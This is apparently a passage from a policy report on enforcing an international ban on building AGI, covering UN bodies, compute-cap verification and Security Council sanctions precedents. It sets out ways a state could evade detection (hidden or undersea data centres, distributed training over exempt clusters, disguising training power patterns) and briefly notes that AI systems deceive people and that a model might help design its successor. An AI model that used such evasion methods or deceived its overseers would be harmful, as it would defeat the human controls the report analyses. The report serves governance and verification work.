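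The panel may be reluctant to take up AGI. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn quoted Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI, though one group covered misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Bengio said most members were more worried about present harms, inequality and human rights. He expected the report to mention that AI systems deceive people, but not that this could plausibly lead to a loss of control. Glenn was campaigning for an AGI group, so he had a reason to choose that quotation. But if Bengio was right about his colleagues, the Security Council could not yet rely on the panel to make the scientific case a ban would need.

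The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the 18-page summary of the session that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. Child protection was one of the summary's recurring themes. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

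Including every country gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything specific. A yearly meeting would also be too slow to manage a compute cap.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a paper from November, proposes that states explore a UN platform with more capacity to coordinate and carry out policy. It also calls for the UN's work on AI to respect the sovereign equality of states. Many governments would welcome that principle, but it would be hard to reconcile with a regime in which two or five countries had vetoes.

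### Deciding when the ban may end

The hardest job to assign is deciding when AGI is safe to build. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that set specific conditions for its own end. Most only have rules for how a dissatisfied state may leave.

Finke imagines one option, a council of AI safety researchers whose approval the parties would need before they raised the compute cap. The researchers could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the ban. But governments might disagree with the estimate, or care more about unemployment than about extinction. Alternatively, the researchers could check whether anyone had solved a fixed list of safety problems. This would be easier to verify, but developers would have a strong incentive to meet the conditions on paper without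 making their systems safe.

Safety tests can also mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. Some testers drew out harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test questions. After the challenge opened to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. Testing superintelligence would be harder still, because nobody could train it under a ban. Researchers would have to extrapolate from the weaker models that were permitted, and a good safety record with those would be only weak evidence about the forbidden ones.

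Even with an accurate estimate of the risk, governments would have to decide how much to accept. Some might accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for new medicines and faster growth, while others would refuse. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban until there was both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A panel of scientists could assess only whether the first condition had been met.

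The 2023 draft would give the decision to its future agency, which would also research how to control powerful AI. The agency's researchers would be judging their own work, and after years of preparation they might be eager to go ahead. A joint project would have the same conflict of interest unless someone outside it had the final say.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would have to agree to relax the restrictions. The conditions might include a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Finke would set an initial five-year term, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption,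 and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the ban by two years or end it.

If the Security Council had imposed the ban, its members would have to make this decision themselves. They could ask the Scientific Panel for advice, but the panel would first need members willing to work on AGI.

If the decision-makers could not agree, Scher and colleagues' ban would continue, because it has no end date. Either the United States or China could therefore keep it in force, as any permanent member could with an open-ended Council resolution. Under Finke's plan, a state that wanted to resume the race could refuse both the new conditions and an extension, and wait for the five years to run out. For anyone who accepts the case for a ban, letting it continue in a deadlock is safer, because lifting it too early could be irreversible. Lifting it too late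 would also lead to deaths, since better AI might have produced cures sooner.

A ban that is too hard to lift might also drive states to leave, or keep them from joining. Scher and colleagues would make leaving difficult by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke would require only four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

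## Verifying that no one is building AGI

To judge whether a state had broken the rules, a treaty agency would need to know where the AI chips were and what they were being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares is within the rules, and that the state has no other large source of computing. A violator needs to evade only one check, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check, which for an AGI treaty is probably the search for undeclared chips.

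### Declaring data centres

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state would have 120 days to give the technical agency a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list where the chips were, what type they were and how they were connected, with serial numbers where possible. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them in secret.

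Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic arms were. In the first few years after it took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections. Governments could register large AI data centres just as readily, because these are hard to hide and the press has already reported on many of them. But a register contains only what a state chooses to declare, so inspectors need other evidence to compare it with.

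Scher and colleagues would locate the largest clusters first, because these could exceed the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP soonest. The times in the table assume that each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly two-fifths of its top speed with 16-bit numbers, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The outward signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten and, for the smallest clusters, from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

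| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Outward signs | Deadline for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Draws 10 megawatts and has large cooling towers | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | Fits in a 12-metre container | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | Uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes | Year 2 |

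Each deadline falls before the smallest clusters in its group could finish a forbidden training run, but larger clusters would be faster. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish in just over three days, about a week before its deadline.

### Counting chips from factory to site

Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to installation at a registered site. This is feasible because few factories make advanced chips, and under Scher and colleagues' draft, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

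The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors permanently monitor the gates of each other's missile factories. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some. Chips are smaller than missiles, and an inspector can't easily tell what one does by looking at it. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre gates as highly feasible within two years. The fences and cameras that companies already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

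Monitoring factories would not account for chips already in use. To find those, investigators would have to work through the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch AI has tried something similar with public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could still be unaccounted for. A violator with only 1 per cent of those could break the cap in about three days.

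Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres containing about 15 per cent of the chips, though it searched only for large data centres. Governments could do better because they can demand records and question sellers. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace, since the last accurate record may name a company that no longer has them.

### Finding undeclared sites

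Satellites can already find large data centres without the host country's help. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A 10,000-chip data centre needs large cooling towers but may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have such towers. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because they can use the same chillers as a hotel.

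Those results come from sites that nobody was trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100 chips in an undersea data center, but only under demanding conditions. Satellite images would probably reveal the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. A disused mine would be easier to maintain than an undersea site, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not fully rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

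Electricity use can narrow the search for data centres, because a large one needs as much power as a heavy industrial plant. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into one. Once inside, they would immediately recognise a data centre from its server racks and cooling.

A government that suspected a site in another country could request a challenge inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council's approval, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Operators would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed in a day, but they would have ample time to delete the model or send a copy elsewhere. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, and the United States and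 China would both have to approve each one. A government would therefore need a good idea of where to look before requesting an inspection.

### Training on many small clusters

MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from registration. At the speed assumed in the table, such a cluster performs 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. It would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training needs approval, and about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed. Either way, a single exempt cluster is too slow to be much of a threat.

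A hundred unregistered sites would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Their chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices. Combining the sites would still be illegal, because the draft treats chips networked for the same job as one cluster. But inspectors would have to discover both the sites and the connection between them.

In ordinary training, chips exchange data after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. Each cluster keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps on different data. The clusters then send each other compressed summaries of the changes to their copies, average them, and continue from the result. When developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, its sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed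 and Decentralised Training* (2025). The developers could also have varied the interval to disguise the pattern.

MIRI studied this threat to its own proposal in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which simulates exempt clusters joined by connections of 100 megabits a second, similar to home broadband. Two of them could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years, using hardware that costs $1.6 million. Larger groups waste more of their work because the copies of the model drift apart. With 101 clusters, the computing is only about a quarter as useful as it would be in one building. At that rate, the hundred clusters in the example would need about ten weeks to match a 10^24 FLOP run in one building.

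Distributed training could break MIRI's cap cheaply, but matching the largest models this way would cost far more. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 4,700 exempt clusters and $3.8 billion of hardware. The resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-designed run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one data centre, because the clusters have too little memory for a model of the right size. These figures extrapolate from smaller experiments, and better methods could lower the costs.

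Small clusters still use a noticeable amount of electricity. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock. This would stand out on the meter of a household or a small business, where use normally falls at night. BC Hydro, the electricity company in British Columbia, faced a similar problem with cannabis growers, who were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites. It cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the amount on customers' meters.

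A careful violator would hide each cluster inside a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal one, too many to search completely. But reaching 10^26 FLOP within two years would take about 130 hidden clusters, and inspectors would have to find only one to expose the project. If they visited 2,650 randomly chosen sites a year, they would cover about 2.25 per cent of the total in two years, and their chance of missing every cluster would be roughly 0.9775^130, or 5 per cent. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

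Inspectors are less likely to catch a violator who uses fewer clusters. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of success. Parshall gives no figure for MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, but if two clusters were enough to reach it, as Rahman calculates, the same arithmetic gives about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspection could plausibly enforce a cap near today's frontier, but it would be a poor way to enforce MIRI's lower cap.

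The method also depends on accurate electricity records, so it suits a government searching for private violators on its own territory. A government hiding its own project could falsify the records or generate power off the grid. Foreign inspectors could not make up for this by searching at random, because 20 visits a year would give them about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the 130 clusters over two years.

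Rahman recommends tracking individual chips, examining financial records and limiting both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. MIRI's draft already limits memory, and Parshall estimates that obeying this limit would raise the number of clusters needed for 10^26 FLOP from 131 to 298. States could also exempt only smaller clusters from registration, perhaps those with up to eight H100s, but more owners would then have to register. If a violator rented chips from several cloud companies instead of buying them, the companies would have to share customer information to detect the violation.

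Some critics think the whole approach is doomed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governments could control it only by controlling networked computers in general. It warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman's cost figures suggest that the largest runs are still detectable, but Mueller's objection is already strong for runs just above 10^24 FLOP.

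### What the chips are doing

Companies would still use registered chips to run existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training new ones. A power meter on the data centre's supply is one promising way to do so. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips answering users' requests have no such regular rhythm.

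*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated power readings. The method follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, that rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site where no training took place. Inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods before accusing anyone.

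The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one worked well, varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. This is encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre with many chips. Other computing work with a regular cycle could also trigger the alarm.

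Scher and colleagues also suggest slowing the connections between chips, since running a model usually requires much less communication than training one. This is less useful against training methods that need little communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

A power meter also can't show whether a training run is allowed, so inspectors need a record of the run to check that. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and an inspector could later check the snapshot against that record. A developer who had secretly trained a different model would have no truthful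 record that matched the snapshot.

Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues would combine this with power readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done in total. If a company's declared work accounted for only 70 per cent of that total, the company would have to explain the rest. This approach could work with existing chips, but researchers have yet to solve several technical problems, and someone would have to build the trusted clusters. A small forbidden job could also go undetected if it fell within the margin of error.

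If these methods were not ready when a treaty took effect, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues' draft requires this wherever the agency cannot rule out forbidden use. This approach is reliable and needs no new technology, but governments might be unwilling to shut down services that millions of people use.

### Tamper-resistant chips

Chips themselves could provide some of the evidence. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software, and that software could keep a signed log of everything the chip did. If chips also needed the regularly renewed permits that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, an undeclared cluster would stop working once its permits expired, even if inspectors never found it.

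Today's chips are not secure enough to rely on for verification. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. A state would have far more resources and unlimited access to its own chips. States also might not trust a chip that a rival had designed. If the hardware had a flaw, they usually couldn't repair it after manufacture, and in the worst case they would have to replace millions of chips.

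Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip designs able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress since then. Until such designs exist, the treaty would need to rely on inspectors. Even a perfect design would not secure older chips that lack it, which a violator would prefer to use.

### Checking for forbidden research

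A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on training because research may leave little physical evidence. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside former AI companies. Someone who left a well-known laboratory and had no visible job would attract attention. Officials from the researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent mistreatment, but their presence might discourage honest answers.

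If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code for a monitored training run, it would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. However, researchers can test many ideas with much less computing than such a run uses. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under three minutes at the speed assumed here.

The people involved are the best remaining source of evidence. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers, voiding any contract that requires their silence, and offering asylum to them and their families. States might also pay for information, although some governments would see that as bribing their citizens to betray them. The existing nuclear regime gives informants no such protection from their own governments.

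Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each member of a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent in a project of 500 people, but about 18 per cent in a project of 20. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal people and watching them closely.

Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six largely independent layers of verification. States could start using these three soon, whereas the technical layers need more development. But these three are less independent of each other than they may appear, because a small and loyal team could defeat them all at once.

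Forbidden research by existing models on registered chips is the hardest violation to rule out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not helping to design its successor.

### What nuclear inspectors can find

The IAEA is good at monitoring the nuclear sites it knows about. It watches more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors compare a state's accounts with the nuclear material they find, and a broken seal is a sign that someone may have moved material. An AI agency could use cameras and seals to monitor chips in much the same way.

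Inspectors have a much weaker record with undeclared sites. Iraq was a party to the NPT and let inspectors see its declared material while it secretly worked on enriching uranium. Some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly. The full programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They relied on intelligence from governments and defectors to decide where to look.

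In response, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places, including some where a state has declared no nuclear material. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted it. But states have to agree to it separately, and Iran had not done so when an exiled opposition group revealed its secret nuclear sites in 2002. IAEA inspectors then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Governments later gave the agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared work.

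In both countries, outsiders supplied the first clue and inspectors confirmed it. An AI agency would probably depend on outsiders in the same way, but it would have less time. Iran's secret programme ran for several years before anyone exposed it, and had still not produced a bomb. A thousand undeclared H100s could exceed MIRI's cap in four weeks.

Inspectors may also find less evidence if they arrive late. Enriched uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect years later, even from a cleaned room. A training run leaves no comparable residue. Once the operators had erased the chips and moved the model, inspectors might find only an undeclared data centre. That would itself be a violation, but it would not show what the operators had built there.

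### Protecting commercial and military secrets

Companies and governments have good reasons to dislike inspectors. An inspector who examines a company's training code, data and weights sees almost everything that makes the company valuable. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the agency would share everything it learned from supervised training runs with the United States and China. A French company would therefore reveal its methods to the two countries that are home to its strongest competitors.

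Such fears have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed nuclear arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead, and on-site inspection came later.

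Baker and colleagues think technology could remove much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A company could place its encrypted model on secure hardware, which would run a test approved by both sides and report only whether the model passed. The company would not see the test questions, and the inspectors would not see the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has used a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. But those partners were willing, and rival states would worry that the other side could break the hardware's security. They could instead run the test on a separate machine under joint guard.

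Simpler safeguards would also help. Inspectors could read code at the developer's site and leave without storage devices, as the draft requires. A meter outside the building would reveal much less than sending an engineer inside. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive military sites. But a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to call a site sensitive, so special treatment for the armed forces would create an obvious hiding place.

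Military planners may worry more about disclosing where AI data centres are than what they contain. A register of the data centres would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because other states could disable the chips if a country broke the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapons. But they could still deter an attack with missiles hidden in submarines, whereas a state that had put nearly all its AI chips in a few known places would have no equivalent reserve.

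### Whose intelligence the Council would use

The Security Council has no spies or satellites of its own. A Council-led agency could send inspectors and collect declarations, but most clues about hidden projects would have to come from governments and companies. The United States and China are best equipped to monitor each other's AI industries. National utilities hold the electricity records, while Nvidia, TSMC and a few other companies hold the most important chip sales records. Governments can order those companies to cooperate or to stay silent.

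Scher and colleagues considered giving their proposed agency its own intelligence service but thought this would be unprecedented and unnecessary, since governments afraid of superintelligence would already want to look for attempts to build it. In their draft, they instead ask states to share what they find, and forbid them to interfere with each other's satellites or hide activities from those satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar ban on interference in their 1972 treaty on missile defences.

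Governments may keep quiet about an ally's violation, or withhold proof of a rival's because sharing it would expose a spy. Intelligence agencies often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so an AI agency might know about a secret data centre but be unable to show the Council how it knew.

Shared intelligence can also be wrong. In February 2003 the United States presented the Council with evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, much of which turned out to be false. UN inspectors in Iraq could check some of the claims, and they had found no such weapons when the United States invaded the following month. Independent inspectors would be just as important for checking accusations about AI, especially for the Council's ten elected members, most of which have little intelligence of their own on the subject. These members could buy commercial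 satellite images of the largest data centres, but for anything smaller they would have to rely on the inspectors or on a permanent member's word.

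## From a detected breach to sanctions

Suppose inspectors find 10,000 undeclared H100 AI chips in a converted factory. If an AGI treaty followed the nuclear model, the technical agency's board would decide whether the state had broken the rules, and the Security Council would decide how to respond. The Council's dealings with North Korea, Iran and Iraq are the best guide to what it might do.

### Who can stop the process

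The agency would first ask for an explanation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unconvincing, another party can request a challenge inspection. The suspected state then has a say in who inspects it, so it could stall by objecting to proposed inspectors. To limit such delays, the technical agency would keep lists of inspectors whom the parties had already approved.

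The board would then vote on whether the state was in breach and whether to report it to the Council. These can be separate votes, months apart. In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009 and reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Council emphasised that breaches of non-proliferation obligations "shall be brought to the attention of the Security Council", which would determine whether they threatened the peace.

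No permanent member could veto a debate, but any seven of the fifteen members could prevent one by not supporting it. After the debate, the Council could issue a statement, but all fifteen members must agree to it, so even an elected member could block it. A binding demand needs a resolution, which a permanent member can veto. The Council has usually started with a demand and a deadline, then voted separately on sanctions if the state ignored them. An accused permanent member could take part in both votes, because the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain does not cover Chapter VII.

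Governments have to carry out the sanctions themselves, and a government that opposes them can fail to enforce them. The Council often appoints a panel of experts for a limited term to watch for this. Using force would take another resolution, and some governments would have to volunteer their armed forces because the Council has none.

| Step | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | The treaty's governing body | Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China |
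| Finding and referral | The same body | A majority on a board like the IAEA's, or either country under the draft |
| Debate | The Council, with nine votes | Any seven members |
| Binding demand | The Council, with nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member |
| Sanctions | The Council, then every government | Any permanent member, or governments that do not enforce them |
| Monitoring of sanctions | The Council, at each renewal | Any permanent member |
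| Force | The Council, then volunteers | Any permanent member, or a lack of volunteers |

### North Korea

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board reported it to the Council the following month. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action, because China and Russia opposed pressuring North Korea. Diplomacy moved to talks among six countries. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later, and 45 months after the withdrawal announcement, all fifteen Council members voted for sanctions in Resolution 1718.

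The Council tightened the sanctions several times up to 2017, as North Korea carried out five more tests. In Resolution 1887, the Council had promised to address any future withdrawal from the NPT "without delay". It also encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to insist on a right to take the equipment back if the buyer left the NPT or broke its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could write the same condition into their contracts, although a government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to return its chips.

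The sanctions on North Korea are still in force, but the UN's experts no longer monitor them. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of their panel, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. By then Russia was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, which the panel had been investigating. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team.

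The Council acted quickly once a nuclear test had removed all doubt, but it could not wait for equivalent proof under an AGI treaty, because by then the forbidden system would exist. Russia's change of course also shows that a permanent member can withdraw its support when its interests change. The sanctions did not stop the weapons programme but may have slowed it, so it is harder to judge whether they failed. Similar sanctions might put more pressure on a country that depended more on foreign trade.

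### Iran and the snapback rule

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005, three years after its secret nuclear sites were exposed, and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

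Western governments had worried in 2015 that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the agreement, therefore included a procedure known as snapback:

1. A country taking part in the agreement tells the Council that Iran is seriously failing to meet its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
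3. If it passes no such resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

The Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a permanent member can use its veto to restore sanctions, whereas a veto would usually block them. The drawback is that one member can do this against the wishes of all the others.

The United States made the first attempt to trigger snapback, in August 2020. Most other Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the agreement, and the Council took no action. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the agreement, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months also received four, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

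Russia still calls the snapback illegal. Iran argues that Resolution 2231 and every measure under it expired on 18 October 2025, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026). If the snapback was valid, the expiry date does not matter, because the earlier sanctions resolutions had come back into force three weeks before. No court has settled the question, so each government acts on its own view.

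Snapback also did little to restore monitoring. It revived a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts, but the panel never started work because Secretary-General Guterres's proposed members did not win approval. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the Council was losing its main source of impartial evidence on violations. An AGI treaty with a snapback rule would need to restore monitoring automatically too.

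By then the dispute had led to war. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel must have been preparing its attack for far longer than a day, so the finding probably affected its timing at most. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA later that month. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

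The board referred the matter to the Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) called it the first such report in 20 years. Twenty-three board members voted for it, three voted against and eight abstained, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran replied that it had denied inspectors access because of the attacks. The next day, Russia and China were already resisting a push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

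In September 2026 the war was at a stalemate, and inspectors still could not verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The Associated Press put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons.

Iran's case shows that a rule written in advance can restore sanctions despite opposition from two permanent members. But the rule could not make those members enforce the sanctions or get inspectors back into the country, and the case did not test snapback against a permanent member. Snapback also restored sanctions that the Council had previously imposed on Iran, whereas there are no AI sanctions to restore. The Council would have to adopt a package in advance and suspend it, and each permanent member would have to accept that its rivals could one day bring the package into force against it.

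### Iraq in the 1990s

The Council has gone furthest in Iraq. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. A special commission, UNSCOM, handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Inspectors could visit sites without notice, copy documents, fly over the country and destroy what they found. A trade embargo would stay in place until they had finished.

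Iraq resisted from the start. In September 1991 its forces surrounded inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq also hid much of its biological weapons programme until 1995. But the inspections largely worked. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

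The arrangement collapsed in 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating and the inspectors left. In December the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for four days without a new Council resolution. Iraq then kept inspectors out until November 2002. Reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi leadership had also damaged trust in the inspectors. An AI agency that relied on American and Chinese intelligence could lose trust in the same way.

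Iraq is good evidence that intrusive inspections can disarm a government that is trying to cheat. But the embargo caused great hardship to Iraqi civilians, and the Council would probably struggle to impose such a regime on a large country that had not just lost a war. The inspections also lasted more than seven years, and the inspectors took four years to learn some of what they needed to know.

### Breakout time and the Council's speed

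Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. If the 10,000 chips in the converted factory are already installed and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about three days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about 290 days.

The table compares this with the time the Council has taken to act. The last column shows how much computing the same chips could do in that time.

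| Case | Time taken | Computing by 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait to a trade embargo, 1990 | 4 days | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| North Korea's first nuclear test to sanctions, 2006 | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Snapback against Iran, 2025 | 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| IAEA report on Iran to first sanctions, 2006 | 322 days | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| North Korea's withdrawal to sanctions, 2003 to 2006 | 45 months | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

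The violator could exceed the cap before even the fastest of these decisions. That would not necessarily be a disaster, because the cap is deliberately low. It matters more whether the Council could act before the violator finished a 10^26 FLOP run. The Council could do so if it moved as fast as it did over Kuwait or used a snapback rule, but not if it moved as slowly as it did over Iran in 2006.

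This comparison is probably too favorable to the Council because it counts time only from when somebody reports the breach, and the chips may have been running for months by then. A violator with 100,000 chips could also finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, just within the snapback period. After a year of algorithmic progress at the tenfold rate, 10,000 chips could achieve the same result in the same time.

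Even prompt sanctions might not stop the training run. A state that already has the chips mainly needs electricity, and an asset freeze or a ban on chip exports would take months or years to have much effect. Sanctions could discourage a government from starting a run or make its next data centre harder to build, but someone would have to turn off the chips to interrupt training that had already begun.

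### Faster measures in the drafts

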